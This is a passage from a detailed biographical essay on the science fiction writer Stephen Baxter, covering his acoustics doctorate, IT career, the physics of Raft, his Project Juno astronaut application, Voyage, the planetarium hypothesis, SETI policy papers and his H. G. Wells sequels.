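# Stephen Baxter: from mathematics and engineering to hard science fiction

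## From Liverpool to full-time writing, 1957 to 1995

Stephen Baxter (born in Liverpool on 13 November 1957) is an English novelist who writes mainly hard science fiction, in which authors work out settings and events from known or carefully altered science. He took a mathematics degree at Cambridge and an engineering doctorate at Southampton, then worked as a teacher and in information technology before becoming a full-time writer in 1995. His longest project is the Xeelee Sequence, a future history that runs from the Big Bang to billions of years past the present. The Xeelee are the powerful aliens who dominate its universe. He has also written alternate history (fiction set in a past or present that split from the real one at some event), sequels to H. G. Wells's novels, children's books and popular science, and has co-written novels with Arthur C. Clarke, Terry Pratchett and Alastair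 Reynolds.

The *About the Author* page of Stephen Baxter's official website lists fifty-four novels, including collaborations and children's books but not story collections or non-fiction. The newest is *Hearthspace*, from September 2025, which is also the last title in SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen*, an entry dated November 2025. Baxter's biography on the same page gives a total of over forty books and more than a hundred short stories, but he signed it in January 2007 and has made only small updates since, so the book count is now far too low.

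### School, and a teacher who wrote radio plays

Baxter first encountered science fiction on television. He told Suffolk Libraries that before he was ten he was following Gerry Anderson's puppet series *Fireball XL5* and *Thunderbirds*, along with the comics and annuals that filled in the same imagined future, a hundred years ahead. He then read the classics, from Asimov to Wells, in old book-club editions from his school library. He borrowed them so fast that the school once barred him from the library, a story he enjoyed telling when he returned years later to open its new one. That detail comes from a long interview he gave in late 2010 to Vector (2011), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA). The interview is the best single account of his early life.

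Isaac Asimov's collection *Nightfall* led Baxter to start trying to write short stories. It included short notes on how Asimov had got started, and Baxter told James Palmer in an interview for the online magazine *Strange Horizons* that he had recognised somebody like himself in them. A teacher who wrote radio plays on the side told him to behave like a professional by finishing each story, typing it and sending it to an editor. His parents found him an old typewriter. He was submitting work from about the age of 16, in 1973 or 1974, but did not sell a story until 1986.

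Baxter told Vector that science fiction had drawn him to science subjects at school, and through them to his mathematics degree, although people often describe him as a scientist who took up fiction. At 15 he already wanted to be a writer, though he thought it was out of reach, and the teacher who worked in radio on the side seemed a realistic model of how a writer might live. Cambridge changed what he wanted to write about. He said that learning the mathematics of relativity gave him a whole new way to see the universe, and he noticed how much real science had never been used in stories.

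### The duct and the sound field

Baxter's Southampton doctorate was in aeronautical engineering and dealt with noise. Sound travels down a duct, such as the casing of a jet engine, in distinct patterns called modes, each with its own shape across the duct. Engineers line ducts with absorbent material and need to predict how much sound the lining will remove. Tests at the National Gas Turbine Establishment in Farnborough had found the greatest absorption at frequencies other than the ones theory predicted. In *Modal power distribution in a duct at high frequency*, Baxter (1983) investigated one possible reason, that the theory might be wrong to assume all the modes carried equal power.

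Checking this by measuring the modes one at a time is impractical at high frequencies because there are too many. In a round duct of radius *a*, their number grows roughly as (*ka*/2)², where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. A duct half a metre in radius carries more than three hundred modes at 4,000 hertz. In *A Two-Microphone Method for the Determination of the Mode Amplitude Distribution*, a later paper from Southampton on the same problem, Joseph (2017) points out that the usual methods need about as many measurements as there are modes. Joseph adds that modes travelling at the same angle to the duct's axis behave almost identically, so an engineer needs to know only how much power travels at each angle.

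Baxter took his own shortcut from architectural acoustics, where the theory of reverberant rooms treats many echoes statistically. He applied the method to readings from a microphone that the experimenters had moved across a test duct, and found that the modes did not share the power equally. Using this distribution in the calculation changed the predicted absorption considerably, but it did not remove the mismatch in frequency that had prompted the project.

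Three years later, under the name S. M. Baxter, he published a book with Christopher Morfey. Both gave their address as Southampton's Institute of Sound and Vibration Research. *Angular Distribution Analysis in Acoustics* (Baxter and Morfey, 1986) presented a new experimental technique for random sound fields. The technique starts from an idealised field whose statistics are the same at every time and place. Baxter and Morfey explain that such a field amounts to plane waves reaching the listener from every angle, with no correlation between waves from different directions. The remaining unknown is how much power arrives from each direction at any one frequency, written *D*(θ, φ), where θ and φ are the two angles that fix a direction.

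Spherical harmonics, written *Y*ₗₘ, do for a sphere roughly what sines and cosines do for a vibrating string. A pattern spread over the sphere can be built up as a weighted sum of them:

*D*(θ, φ) = Σₗ Σₘ *a*ₗₘ *Y*ₗₘ(θ, φ), with *l* running from 0 to *L* and *m* from −*l* to *l*.

The *l* = 0 term is the same in all directions. The *l* = 1 terms let more power come from one side than from the opposite side, and higher values of *l* add finer detail. Each *l* has 2*l* + 1 coefficients, so stopping at order *L* leaves (*L* + 1)² coefficients in total. For *L* = 2, that is 1 + 3 + 5, or nine numbers to describe the sound from all directions.

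Microphones can find those numbers because a wave from the left reaches the left-hand microphone first. In the standard mathematics of such fields, the correlation between two microphones a distance *r* apart is

*C*(*r*) = 4π Σₗ Σₘ *i*ˡ *j*ₗ(*kr*) *a*ₗₘ *Y*ₗₘ(direction of the line between them),

where the *j*ₗ are known functions (spherical Bessel functions) and the sign of *i* depends on convention. The unknown coefficients enter only as multipliers, so measurements at a modest set of spacings and orientations give simultaneous equations to solve for them. If the sound arrives equally from everywhere, only the first coefficient survives and the formula shrinks to a constant times sin(*kr*)/*kr*, the textbook result for a reverberant room.

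That last case links the book to the thesis. The thesis borrowed the theory of the reverberant room, and the book uses the same room as its simplest example before allowing the sound to be uneven. Both describe many waves by a distribution instead of treating them one by one. The book may well have grown out of the doctorate, but calling it the published thesis would go too far, because it presents a general method for sound fields.

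Baxter did not stay in research. In a 1999 interview with Tanya Brown on his official website, he said that the detail tended to drive him crazy and that he preferred the bigger picture and explaining what he found. His supervisor did teach him something a novelist could use, by caring about good writing even in academic work.

### Teaching, the bank and the business degree

He taught maths and physics up to A-level, the examinations English pupils sit at about 18, but when he did so is less clear. In the 1999 interview he placed teaching after the doctorate, and remembered "no money or respect and maximum stress". In 2010 he said he had gone into teaching partly to earn some money while he did the PhD. The two accounts fit together if he was already teaching while he finished the thesis and continued for a while after 1983. He can't have continued for long, because by his account he then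 spent about ten years in industry, and counting back from 1995 puts the start of that work at about 1985.

Baxter's job in industry was in information technology. By 1988 or 1989 he was working at NatWest, a large British high-street bank, and at some point he spent four years commuting to a job in London. He also took a degree in business administration at Henley Management College and became a Chartered Engineer. One reference entry, *Baxter, Stephen 1957–*, describes him as a teacher of "mathematics, physics, and information technology", which appears to combine his teaching with his information technology job. His own biography and the British Council's *Stephen Baxter* list the two separately.

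According to the same reference entry, Baxter also used his business training to write about managing IT. He and David Lisburn published *Reengineering Information Technology: Success through Empowerment* in 1994, the same year he won the Sir Monty Finniston Award for Project Management. *The Role of the IT/IS Manager* followed in 1996, after he had left to write fiction full-time. He also wrote for the *Journal of Sound and Vibration*, the *AIAA Journal* and *Computing*. During the last few years of his day job, he was also writing roughly a novel a year.

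### "The Xeelee Flower" and the market for short stories

All this time he was sending out stories, but there were few places to send them. *New Worlds*, the magazine of the British avant-garde in the 1960s, had ended, and *Interzone* did not begin until 1982. Baxter called the years between them "a bit arid" in a BSFA interview. His first few submissions brought him more notes from magazines that had gone out of business than rejections, and he kept them all. The American digest magazines turned him down as well. He wanted to write hard science fiction on a large scale, which was out of fashion in Britain around 1980.

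Baxter missed *Interzone* for its first couple of years, then found it through an advertisement in the back of a paperback. The magazine bought the first story he sent, "The Xeelee Flower", and rejected the second. He was encouraged to find Paul McAuley in its pages, writing much the kind of fiction Baxter wanted to write. Baxter dates the sale of "The Xeelee Flower" to 1986, and the magazine printed it in its Spring 1987 issue, which is why both years are given as the start of his career.

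Phil Spence, a science fiction fan who worked at NatWest, knew Baxter's name from *Interzone* and persuaded him to attend a convention. There Baxter met other writers and editors, including Robert Holdstock, who later introduced him to Malcolm Edwards, his editor for many years.

Baxter invented the Xeelee as offstage aliens to support the action plot of that first story. In his next story, humans of the far future were losing to a superior race, and he saw that making that race the Xeelee would give him the beginning and the end of "a cosmic saga". The shared background helped him as a beginner because each new story could borrow vocabulary, settings and characters from the last. He told Brown that it had become claustrophobic by the time he had written four novels and a book's worth of stories, though he later went back to it.

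In 2015 Baxter compiled a timeline of the saga for *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, on his official website. It places "The Xeelee Flower" in AD 4922, during an alien occupation of the human worlds, and the last story about five billion years later, when the Milky Way collides with the Andromeda galaxy. It dates *Raft*, his first novel, to AD 104,858, but he chose that date later. Baxter has said that he had not laid out the parameters of the series when he wrote *Raft*, and no Xeelee appear in it.

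### Raft and its one changed number

*Raft* started as a story in the September/October 1989 issue of *Interzone*. According to SFBook's review of the novel, Baxter admitted that he had struggled to fit the idea into a short story. The novel came out in July 1991. That year he also applied unsuccessfully to fly to the Soviet space station Mir.

The premise changes a single constant, the strength of gravity. A ship from Earth has blundered into a universe where gravity is a billion times stronger than in ours, and its crew survived because they emerged in a breathable cloud of gas around a black hole. Five hundred years later, according to Headline's summary, their descendants have split into two groups. Miners live on the Belt, a ring of ramshackle dwellings that orbits the core of a dead star, and dig the core for raw materials. They trade these for food with the scientists on the Raft,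 a structure built from the wreck of the ship. Rees, a young miner, stows away on a flying tree to find out why his world is as it is.

Baxter told Palmer that hard science fiction is unique because the universe is an active character in the story. *Raft* is a good example because a reader can calculate the effects of its stronger gravity with school physics. In metric units, Newton's constant *G* is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in our universe and about 0.067 in Rees's, a billion times larger. Two people of 70 kilograms each, a metre apart, would attract one another with a force of 0.067 × 70 × 70, or roughly 330 newtons, nearly half of what either would weigh on Earth. In *From the Bookshelf*, a reader's review from 2019, krpalmer notes that the characters exert noticeable pulls on each other and that the novel plays on the other sense of "attraction".

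With gravity that strong, a planet with the Earth's mass and size would be a black hole, because its event horizon would be almost 9,000 kilometres in radius and the Earth's radius is under 6,400.

If *G* were a billion times larger, stars would have to be small. A star's central temperature depends on *G* times its mass divided by its radius. For a star to burn at the temperature and density of the Sun's core, its mass must be proportional to the cube of its radius, so *G* times the radius squared must stay fixed. If *G* is a billion times larger, the radius must shrink by the square root of a billion, about 32,000, which would make a copy of the Sun some 44 kilometres across. Its fuel would be proportional to the cube of the radius but its light output only to the radius, so its lifetime would fall a billionfold, from ten billion years to about ten. The stars in *Raft* are a mile across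 and burn out fast. A mile is smaller than this rough rule predicts, but the novel is right that stronger gravity would make stars smaller and shorter-lived.

The dead star that the miners work is harder to defend. In krpalmer's account Rees scrapes iron from a burnt-out star forty-five metres wide; other summaries of the novel make these kernels a hundred yards wide and put the gravity at their surface at five *g*, five times what we feel on Earth. For a uniform ball the surface gravity is

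*g* = (4/3)π*G*ρ*R*,

where ρ is the density and *R* the radius. Solid iron has a density of about 7,870 kilograms per cubic metre. In Rees's universe an iron ball a hundred yards wide would then have a surface gravity of roughly 10,000 *g*, and the forty-five-metre ball would have about 5,000. Nobody could mine that. Nor would it help to suppose that the kernel is spongy, because to bring the smaller ball down to five *g* its average density would have to be only about six times that of air.

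These figures are second-hand and disagree about the width, so the error may lie with the people summarising the book. If gravity were a *million* times stronger than ours, rather than a billion, a solid iron ball forty-five metres wide would have a surface gravity of 5.05 *g*. The five may come from entering the density of iron in grams per cubic centimetre (7.87) into a formula that expects kilograms per cubic metre, which makes the result exactly a thousand times too small, but this is a guess. Even if it is right, the novel is inconsistent, because the kernel's surface gravity requires the million and the attraction between people's bodies requires the billion. At a million times normal gravity, two people a metre apart would attract each other with a third of a newton, about the weight of a slice of bread, and much of the comedy and strangeness of life on the Raft would be lost.

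*Raft* launched Baxter's career. *Timelike Infinity* followed in December 1992, *Anti-Ice* in January 1993, *Flux*, about microscopic people who live in a neutron star, in December 1993, and *Ring* in July 1994. Baxter wrote for money from the start, but he told Brown that he kept his day job while the novels could not pay the bills. He gave it up in 1995. *The Time Ships*, his sequel to Wells's *The Time Machine*, came out that May.

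## Space flight: the Mir application, Voyage and the British Interplanetary Society

Two months before *Raft* came out in July 1991, Helen Sharman, a chemist who had worked for the confectionery company Mars, became the first Briton in space. The biography on Baxter's official website says that he applied in 1991 for the guest place on Mir that Sharman took, but "fell at an early hurdle". The year is almost certainly wrong, though there is no reason to doubt that he applied.

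### The Mir application

Sharman flew under Project Juno, a privately funded scheme to buy a British astronaut a week on the Soviet station. Robin McKie and Nicholas Booth told its history in The Observer a few days before the launch. The organisers announced Juno at the end of June 1989 with full-page newspaper advertisements for an astronaut, no experience necessary. Nearly 13,000 people applied. On 5 November the organisers named four finalists, and three weeks later they chose Sharman and Tim Mace, an army major, on live television. In *My silver space anniversary* (2016), Sharman recalls 18 months of training at Star City, near Moscow, which is consistent with her selection in November 1989 and flight in May 1991.

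Baxter probably answered Juno's advertisements in the second half of 1989, when he was 31. This date is an inference from Juno's timetable. Baxter himself gives 1991, probably because he remembered the application by the year of the flight, but anyone who applied then would have been more than a year too late. A second call for applicants is unlikely, because Juno was short of money by early 1990, when only three companies had signed contracts towards its budget of £16 million.

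Accounts differ on how far Baxter's Mir application got. Baxter said he failed at an early hurdle, but Paul McAuley, the *Interzone* writer he had admired as a beginner, wrote that he had "gotten within an ace of the final cut". McAuley made the claim in *Introduction to Stephen Baxter*, when he introduced Baxter as guest of honour at a convention in 2000. The organisers rejected most applicants at once and sent only 35 for tests at a London clinic, so a near miss at the final cut would put Baxter in or close to that group. The selection had more than one stage, as one unsuccessful applicant recalls in *The Society for Failed Astronauts* (2017) passing the initial selection and then failing the psychological tests. Baxter's version is the better evidence because he was there, it flatters him less, and McAuley was writing a comic tribute.

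Baxter was publishing science fiction before he applied to go to Mir. *Interzone* printed "The Xeelee Flower" in the spring of 1987, two years before the Juno organisers advertised for astronauts. The short story that became *Raft* appeared in the magazine's September/October 1989 issue, at about the time the organisers were choosing their finalists. Publishers have simplified this history. According to a note on the HarperReach website, Baxter failed to become an astronaut in 1991 and then achieved "the next best thing" by becoming a science fiction writer.

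### Voyage

Baxter was 11 when Apollo 11 landed, and he believed the forecasts of bases on Mars by 1980. In a 1999 interview on his official website, he said the space programme had shrunk just as he reached adolescence, and that he became disillusioned during the long wait for the Space Shuttle. An article he found by chance revived his interest. It described the Mars missions NASA had once planned for the 1980s and gave him the idea for *Voyage*, an alternate history published in November 1996.

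Baxter did some of his research at NASA. In a 2016 podcast interview, which *Lightspeed* magazine later printed, he said that the agency had many science fiction fans and had been extremely generous to him. He crawled around a shuttle simulator, watched a launch, and saw some of the plans staff were drawing up in case the agency was ever asked to go to Mars.

In *Voyage*, Baxter wanted a stronger cause for NASA's trip to Mars than the simplest one, President Nixon approving it in 1969. He wrote in Vector in 1998 that he had come to think Apollo was "fundamentally crazy", so a Mars programme would need some way of extending the craziness. Simon Bradshaw quotes that article in *Space alternate history before For All Mankind* (The Space Review, 2020), an update of his 2011 essay for Vector. Bradshaw is a friendly critic who has written two stories with Baxter, one of them set in the world of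 *Voyage*.

The history in *Voyage* diverges from ours on 22 November 1963, when the assassin in Dallas kills Jacqueline Kennedy and cripples the president. The reader learns that Kennedy survived only when the astronauts on the Moon hear his voice in their headsets in 1969. He later urges the country to go to Mars, and his support tips the decision against the Space Shuttle.

Bradshaw admires the choice because it solves two problems. If nobody had shot Kennedy, Baxter would have had to decide how Kennedy handled Vietnam and whether he stuck with Apollo. Kennedy's motives for the Moon landing were partly diplomatic, and the space historian Dwayne Day has argued that he might have reviewed the plan in a second term. Many historians also think that respect for the dead president protected Apollo's budget. Baxter's Kennedy, wounded and widowed, commands the same respect and is still alive in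 1969 to call for further space exploration.

*Voyage* opens with the launch of the Mars mission, Ares, then goes back to Apollo 11 and alternates between the flight and the decade and a half of planning that led to it. The reader knows from the start that Natalie York gets a seat, but not how she gets it. An attentive reader can also notice that some people and plans in the planning chapters are missing from the flight, and guess what went wrong. The BBC's 1999 radio version told the events in chronological order.

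Baxter based several characters in *Voyage* on real people. Bradshaw identifies the project manager Bert Seger as Joe Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, and the rocket engineer Hans Udet as Arthur Rudolph, who had worked at Peenemünde, the German wartime rocket centre. Scenes copied from real incidents are hard to fault as unrealistic. But Bradshaw points out that the space enthusiasts most likely to enjoy the book are also the most likely to recognise where each scene came from.

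Ares lands in 1986 in Mangala Vallis, a region of dried-out riverbeds. To send three people to Mars, NASA has sacrificed other space science, including missions such as Voyager, so it knows little about the outer planets. It has no shuttle and no money for a second landing. It has also cut the Moon landings even more than the real NASA did, losing the later flights that would have taught scientists most. In reality, Apollo's planners intended ten landings, and six succeeded. According to Bradshaw, the last three, with their longer stays and lunar rovers, accounted for about 75 per cent of the surface exploration time and of the rock samples, and 95 per cent of the distance covered.

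McAuley's introduction describes the subject of *Voyage* as "NASA's great lost opportunity". Bradshaw calls the imagined mission glorious, "but a glorious dead end", and the details of the plot support him. Baxter agreed with both in 2016. He described Ares as a quick trip to Mars without much of a follow-on, but said it would still have been a fantastic adventure. He added that one geologist on Mars for a day could probably achieve more than all the probes sent so far. He clearly wished the mission had happened, but he included its drawbacks in full in the novel.

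Two more novels about NASA followed, each with its own characters and version of events. *Titan* (1997), which Baxter called "an angry book", sends a crew on a one-way trip to Saturn's largest moon in the last remaining hardware of the American space programme. The novel predicted the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* six years before it happened. In *Moonseed* (1998) an alien technology is turning the Earth's rock into energy, and NASA has only months to improvise a flight to the Moon.

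### The planetarium hypothesis

Baxter is a Fellow of the British Interplanetary Society (BIS), which studies and promotes space flight. He told Vector in 2010 that he had written a few academic papers when he thought his ideas were original enough for proper scrutiny, and that the society's journals were an outlet for them. He had also worked on BIS study projects. He called this work a sideline to his fiction, but said that presenting papers to rooms full of professors shaped his thinking and gave him material.

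His popular science writing grew out of talks in libraries. After his first few novels, audiences asked him about global warming or going to Mars as often as about the books, and he began to research such questions to give sensible answers. He turned the research into magazine articles and then into *Deep Future* (January 2001), a non-fiction survey of possible future histories.

His best-known paper appeared in the society's journal the same year. It deals with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that alien civilisations seem likely and yet we have found no sign of them. Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, suggests that we may be living in an artificial universe, perhaps a form of virtual reality, built to make the sky look empty.

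A perfect simulation is one that no measurement made from inside could expose, so it has to reproduce everything its inhabitants might measure. Baxter made this more than a story idea by using quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy needed for simulations of different sizes and qualities. He then compared the results with the energy an advanced civilisation could supply.

For the second step he used a scale that the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* gives the usual figures. A Type I civilisation commands the energy of its planet, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II commands that of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Baxter concludes that a Type III civilisation could perfectly simulate a world containing humanity as it is now, but that no conceivable machine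 could perfectly simulate a single connected human culture spread across about 100 light years.

A much cruder sum than Baxter's shows why there should be limits of this kind. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* costs at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, that comes to about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. A Type II civilisation could then erase some 10⁴⁹ bits a second and a Type III civilisation some 10⁶⁰. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If the machine had to erase just one bit per atom per second, Type II would fall about ten times short and Type III would have ten billion times more than it needed. A sphere 100 light years across holds around two thousand stars, most of them smaller than the Sun, with something like 10⁶⁰ atoms between them. That would use up the whole Type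 III budget.

The calculation comes close to both of Baxter's results, partly by luck. One bit per atom per second is far too low for a perfect simulation, because atoms change much faster than that. A stricter standard would put the limit well below 100 light years.

If Baxter's limit holds, people could in principle test the hypothesis by settling a region more than 100 light years wide and staying in touch. If they still found no flaw in the sky, they could rule out a perfect planetarium. A cruder one that faked only what our telescopes can resolve would take longer to rule out, but its builders would have to keep ahead of our instruments.

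Universe Today reports a common complaint about all such ideas, that they can't be refuted because any physics we use against them might be part of the simulation. The complaint also applies to Baxter's limit of 100 light years. He used the physics we observe to calculate how much the builders could simulate, so we can rely on his figure only if the universe outside the planetarium obeys the same laws.

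The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković has a different objection to assuming that Type III civilisations exist. In a 2008 paper that Universe Today describes, he argued that advanced societies would rather make their computing compact and efficient than spread through a galaxy. Such a society would have little reason to build a planetarium for anyone else.

Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) lists Baxter's planetarium idea near the older "zoo" hypothesis, in which advanced civilisations share a policy of avoiding contact with newcomers. Baxter's version has the advantage of needing only one civilisation to build the planetarium, whereas the zoo fails if any civilisation breaks the policy. In 2003, two years after Baxter's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his better-known argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Bostrom was asking how probable it is that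 we are simulated, while Baxter was trying to explain why we have not detected other civilisations.

At the same time, Baxter was giving the Fermi paradox other answers in fiction. The *Manifold* novels, *Time* (1999), *Space* (2000) and *Origin* (2001), put the same characters into three universes, each with its own explanation of why humans have not heard from aliens. Their hero is Reid Malenfant, who in *Time* is an entrepreneur trying to reach the asteroids with big, crude rockets and very little safety testing. Baxter lists his scientific sources for *Time* in an appendix and then adds, "The rest is fiction," according to a review on the British science fiction site Ansible.

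In about 2005 Baxter told Palmer that he instinctively felt it was absurd to think ours were the only minds in the universe. But he thought people had searched hard enough to be fairly sure that there was no civilisation like ours on this side of the Galaxy's core. He concluded that aliens exist and must be very strange.

He returned to the question through the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who told the BIS in 1948 that humanity might one day join a community of worlds. In *Where Was Everybody?*, Baxter (2012) asks why older races have not already built that community, since they have had time to colonise the Galaxy many times over.

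### Planning for a signal

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) consists mainly of looking for signals. By February 2008 Baxter belonged to an International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) group that prepares for a detection and would give advice after one. The IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *SETI Post-Detection* lists 22 members at that date, under the physicist Paul Davies. Most were astronomers or SETI researchers, among them Martin Rees and Jill Tarter, while Baxter represented the BIS.

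Another member was John Elliott, who studies how one might decipher an alien message. He and Baxter wrote a pair of papers that came out in 2012. In *A SETI metapolicy*, they note that people were actively searching for alien signals, but the only agreed public policy on finding one was a 1989 protocol, which covers the immediate aftermath. They set out other areas that need a policy, including the rationale for SETI, how much to invest in it, and what to do with an alien artefact, which might be in somebody's possession and so raises different problems from a radio signal. They also discuss how to approach direct contact.

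The second paper, *The DISC Quotient*, is about telling the public. A signal might look meaningful for years before anyone could read it, and newspapers would want to know how important it was in the meantime. Elliott and Baxter propose a score, the Decipherment Impact of a Signal's Content, which is meant to express the significance of a complex, possibly readable signal while work on it continues. *Beyond the Beacon*, an October 2026 paper on how states and companies might compete over a detected signal, cites the scale. Baxter is also listed on the *Researchers* page of the University of St Andrews' SETI Post-Detection Hub, which Elliott coordinates.

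### Space policy and survival

Baxter was most critical of space policy in 1999, when the first parts of the International Space Station had just reached orbit. He told Brown that the station was "a total waste of time" and would teach nobody anything that Mir could not have taught more cheaply. He was annoyed that threatened cuts to NASA's budget had hit unmanned science and spared the station. He would have scrapped it and spent the money on robot probes and a manned base on the Moon, which is three days away and might have water. He wanted poets, artists and science fiction writers to go there too. He would still have signed up for a week in Earth orbit, about as long as Sharman had spent on Mir, but would accept months of weightlessness only for something like a flight past Mars.

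By 2005 Baxter was kinder to NASA. He told Palmer that its astronauts had lost exploration as a goal because the years after Apollo were a bad time for it, and he approved of President George W. Bush's plan to send people back to the Moon and on to Mars, provided it was carried out. In 2016 an interviewer quoted his old remark that NASA had become "sclerotic". Baxter said that this had perhaps been true fifteen years earlier, but that the agency was now going more in the right direction and its robot probes had transformed humanity's view of the universe. He was also milder about the space station, granting that it had kept people in space and taught some lessons, but he still thought the money could have done much more. He did not expect to see anyone walk on Mars in his lifetime.

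Baxter's main argument for going into space is that it would protect the Earth. He told Palmer that mining and energy generation disfigure the planet and could move elsewhere, leaving it to support life. Civilisation could then keep growing without ruining its home. In 2016 he made the same case and added that people scattered around the solar system could not all die in one disaster. He admitted that the big obstacle is the cost of getting off the Earth. Timing is also a problem, because he expected the worst dangers soon. In 1999 he called the next century "probably the bottleneck", with population, food production and water use all heading the wrong way, but said he saw no limit for humanity if it got through and began to reach off the planet.

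When Brown asked why his recent books were so gloomy, Baxter answered that optimism and pessimism depend on the timescale. He said that giving humanity five more years is pessimistic and giving it five million sounds optimistic, but the universe will last trillions of times longer than that.

In 2016 Baxter's main worry was climate change. He supported the United Nations' efforts on it, though imperfect, and thought there was still time to clean up the power supply. He described himself as "fundamentally an optimist" and gave the Cold War as his reason. He said his generation had assumed they would never plant a tree in the garden and see it fully grown, even though they had not expected the bombs to fall the next day.

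## The H. G. Wells sequels, the awards and the critics

Baxter wrote *The Time Ships* for the centenary of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, and it came out in May 1995. According to SF Encyclopedia, he had the approval of Wells's estate. He needed it because Wells had died in 1946 and his books were still in copyright in Britain. More than twenty years later the estate authorised a second sequel, *The Massacre of Mankind*, which suggests that it received the first one well.

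The novelist Tom Huddleston, who recommends the book in Five Books' *Books by Stephen Baxter*, is generally suspicious of modern sequels to classics but thinks this one works. In his view, Baxter noticed that Wells had built his future from the most advanced scientific and social ideas of the 1890s, and carried on from there.

### How the histories branch

Wells left room for a sequel. His Traveller comes home from the year 802,701, where the Morlocks live underground and eat the small, gentle Eloi, who live on the surface. He has lost Weena, an Eloi who befriended him, in a forest fire. The next day he sets off again, and Wells never explains what became of him. In Baxter's novel, he is going back to save Weena.

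He doesn't get there. On the way the daytime sky goes dark and stays dark, so he stops in AD 657,208 and finds Morlocks far more civilised than the ones he remembers. One of them, Nebogipfel, works out what has happened. A friend published the Traveller's story of his first journey, and its readers went on to make a different future, so the one with Weena in it no longer lies ahead of him.

The Traveller then goes back to 1873 to persuade his younger self to give up the research. If there were only one history he could not succeed, because without the research there would be no machine to bring him there. Baxter avoids the contradiction by letting histories branch. The Traveller's arrival starts a new history, and his younger self can give up the research there without changing the history the older man came from. The physicist David Deutsch had argued for much the same solution in 1991,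 using Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal that quantum events divide the world into many. But travelling forward from a changed past can only bring the Traveller to a changed future, so each attempt to put things right takes him further from Weena.

Soldiers from 1938 arrive at the younger man's house in a time-travelling tank. In their history the First World War has lasted 24 years and London lies under a dome. The Traveller and Nebogipfel escape from there to the Paleocene, more than fifty million years ago. British troops follow them, a German aircraft bombs the camp, and the survivors found a colony called First London. When the two travellers move forward again, they watch a human history that began before apes existed. Its people ruin the Earth and leave for the stars. Fifty million years on, intelligent swarms of microscopic machines are planning a voyage to the beginning of the universe,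 where all the histories start. Baxter told Vector that he had meant to push time travel and the changing of history about as far as they could go.

At the end of the novel, the branching histories form a loop. In 1871 a stranger gave the young Traveller a sample of Plattnerite, the radioactive material that makes his machine work. The stranger turns out to be the Traveller himself, whom the machines' successors have returned to his original history. By the novel's rules, this visit should create another branch. Baxter's convenient solution is to give the successors control over the histories, which also allows the Traveller a last trip to the right version of the year 802,701. He reaches Weena in time to save her and destroys his time machine.

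### Wells's furniture and later physics

Much of the book comes from Wells's other fiction. Nebogipfel is named after a character in "The Chronic Argonauts", Wells's early attempt at a time-travel story, and Plattnerite recalls "The Plattner Story". The Babble Machines that broadcast propaganda in the domed London come from *When the Sleeper Wakes*.

The German bomb comes from *The World Set Free* (1914). An article in The Great Ideas (2022) explains that Wells misunderstood radioactivity, so his atomic bombs keep exploding while their cores of Carolinum, an invented element, decay. Baxter kept the mistake, which suits a story set in Wells's universe. He may even have exaggerated it, since the bombs in *The Time Ships* burn for years. Wells gave Carolinum a half-life of 17 days, which would leave a bomb with only a three-millionth of its power after a year.

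Other parts of the novel depend on physics that Wells could not have known in 1895. The sky goes dark because the Morlocks have enclosed the Sun in a shell to catch its energy, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson published in 1960. Ordinary humans live on the sunlit inside. A shell the size of Venus's orbit, for example, would have an area of 4π × (1.08 × 10⁸)², or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres, nearly 290 million times the surface of the Earth. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel, whom Baxter shows working on time travel in 1938, helps the travellers escape from that year. In 1949 the real Gödel showed that Einstein's equations allow a rotating universe in which a traveller could follow a path into his own past.

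### The Massacre of Mankind and the Wells Society

A 2015 headline in Stephen Baxter's *News archive* called his next Wells book an "unofficial" sequel to *The War of the Worlds*, but the critic Duncan Lunan, in *The Massacre of Mankind by Stephen Baxter*, describes the finished novel as authorised by the estate. The estate may have agreed after the announcement. By the time *The Massacre of Mankind* came out on 19 January 2017, Baxter hardly needed permission in Britain. Copyright there lasts until the end of the seventieth year after an author's death, and Wells's books had become free to use on 1 January.

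In Wells's 1898 novel, the Martians land in Surrey, wreck southern England and die of earthly infections. Baxter brings them back about twenty years later, in a twentieth century so changed by the first invasion that the First World War never took place. He follows Wells's manner closely. Wells left his main characters unnamed, and Lunan points out that Baxter is the first to name them. The artilleryman, who predicted in the original that some people would hunt other humans for the Martians, is now called Bert Cook and becomes one of those collaborators himself.

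Baxter, a Vice-President of the H. G. Wells Society, had discussed remakes and sequels of *The War of the Worlds* ten years earlier, in a talk at a society seminar in London in September 2007. The society's journal printed the talk as *H. G. Wells's The War of the Worlds as a Controlling Metaphor*, which covers a century of these works. Baxter argues that Wells's central theme is the invasion of the homeland, and that film-makers understood this when they moved the Martians to their own country and time. George Pal's 1953 film used the Martians to stand for Soviet power, and Steven Spielberg's 2005 film borrowed its images from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wells wanted to unsettle the imperial British, and reminded them of what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians.

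Baxter was also interested in what happens after the Martians die. The first sequel, which the American astronomer Garrett Serviss wrote within months, sends Thomas Edison to Mars with a fleet that floods the planet. Baxter enjoyed the speculation but noted that letting the Americans win throws away Wells's attack on complacency. He took more from *Scarlet Traces*, a 2003 graphic novel in which Britain masters the Martians' technology and becomes rich, feared and corrupt. Even winning a war can damage a country. Baxter thought the best of these writers understood that nothing is the same after an invasion on that scale, and his own alternate history starts from the same idea.

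According to the H. G. Wells Society's *Anticipations*, Baxter was one of two plenary speakers at the society's conference in Woking in July 2016. Wells wrote *The War of the Worlds* in the town, and Baxter returned there to give another talk on 21 September, Wells's 150th birthday. In March 2017 he wrote *My Favourite Martians* for the UK SETI Research Network, praising Wells for devising a logically consistent alien species with an ecology, a physiology, a history and a sensible military strategy.

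### Government by experts

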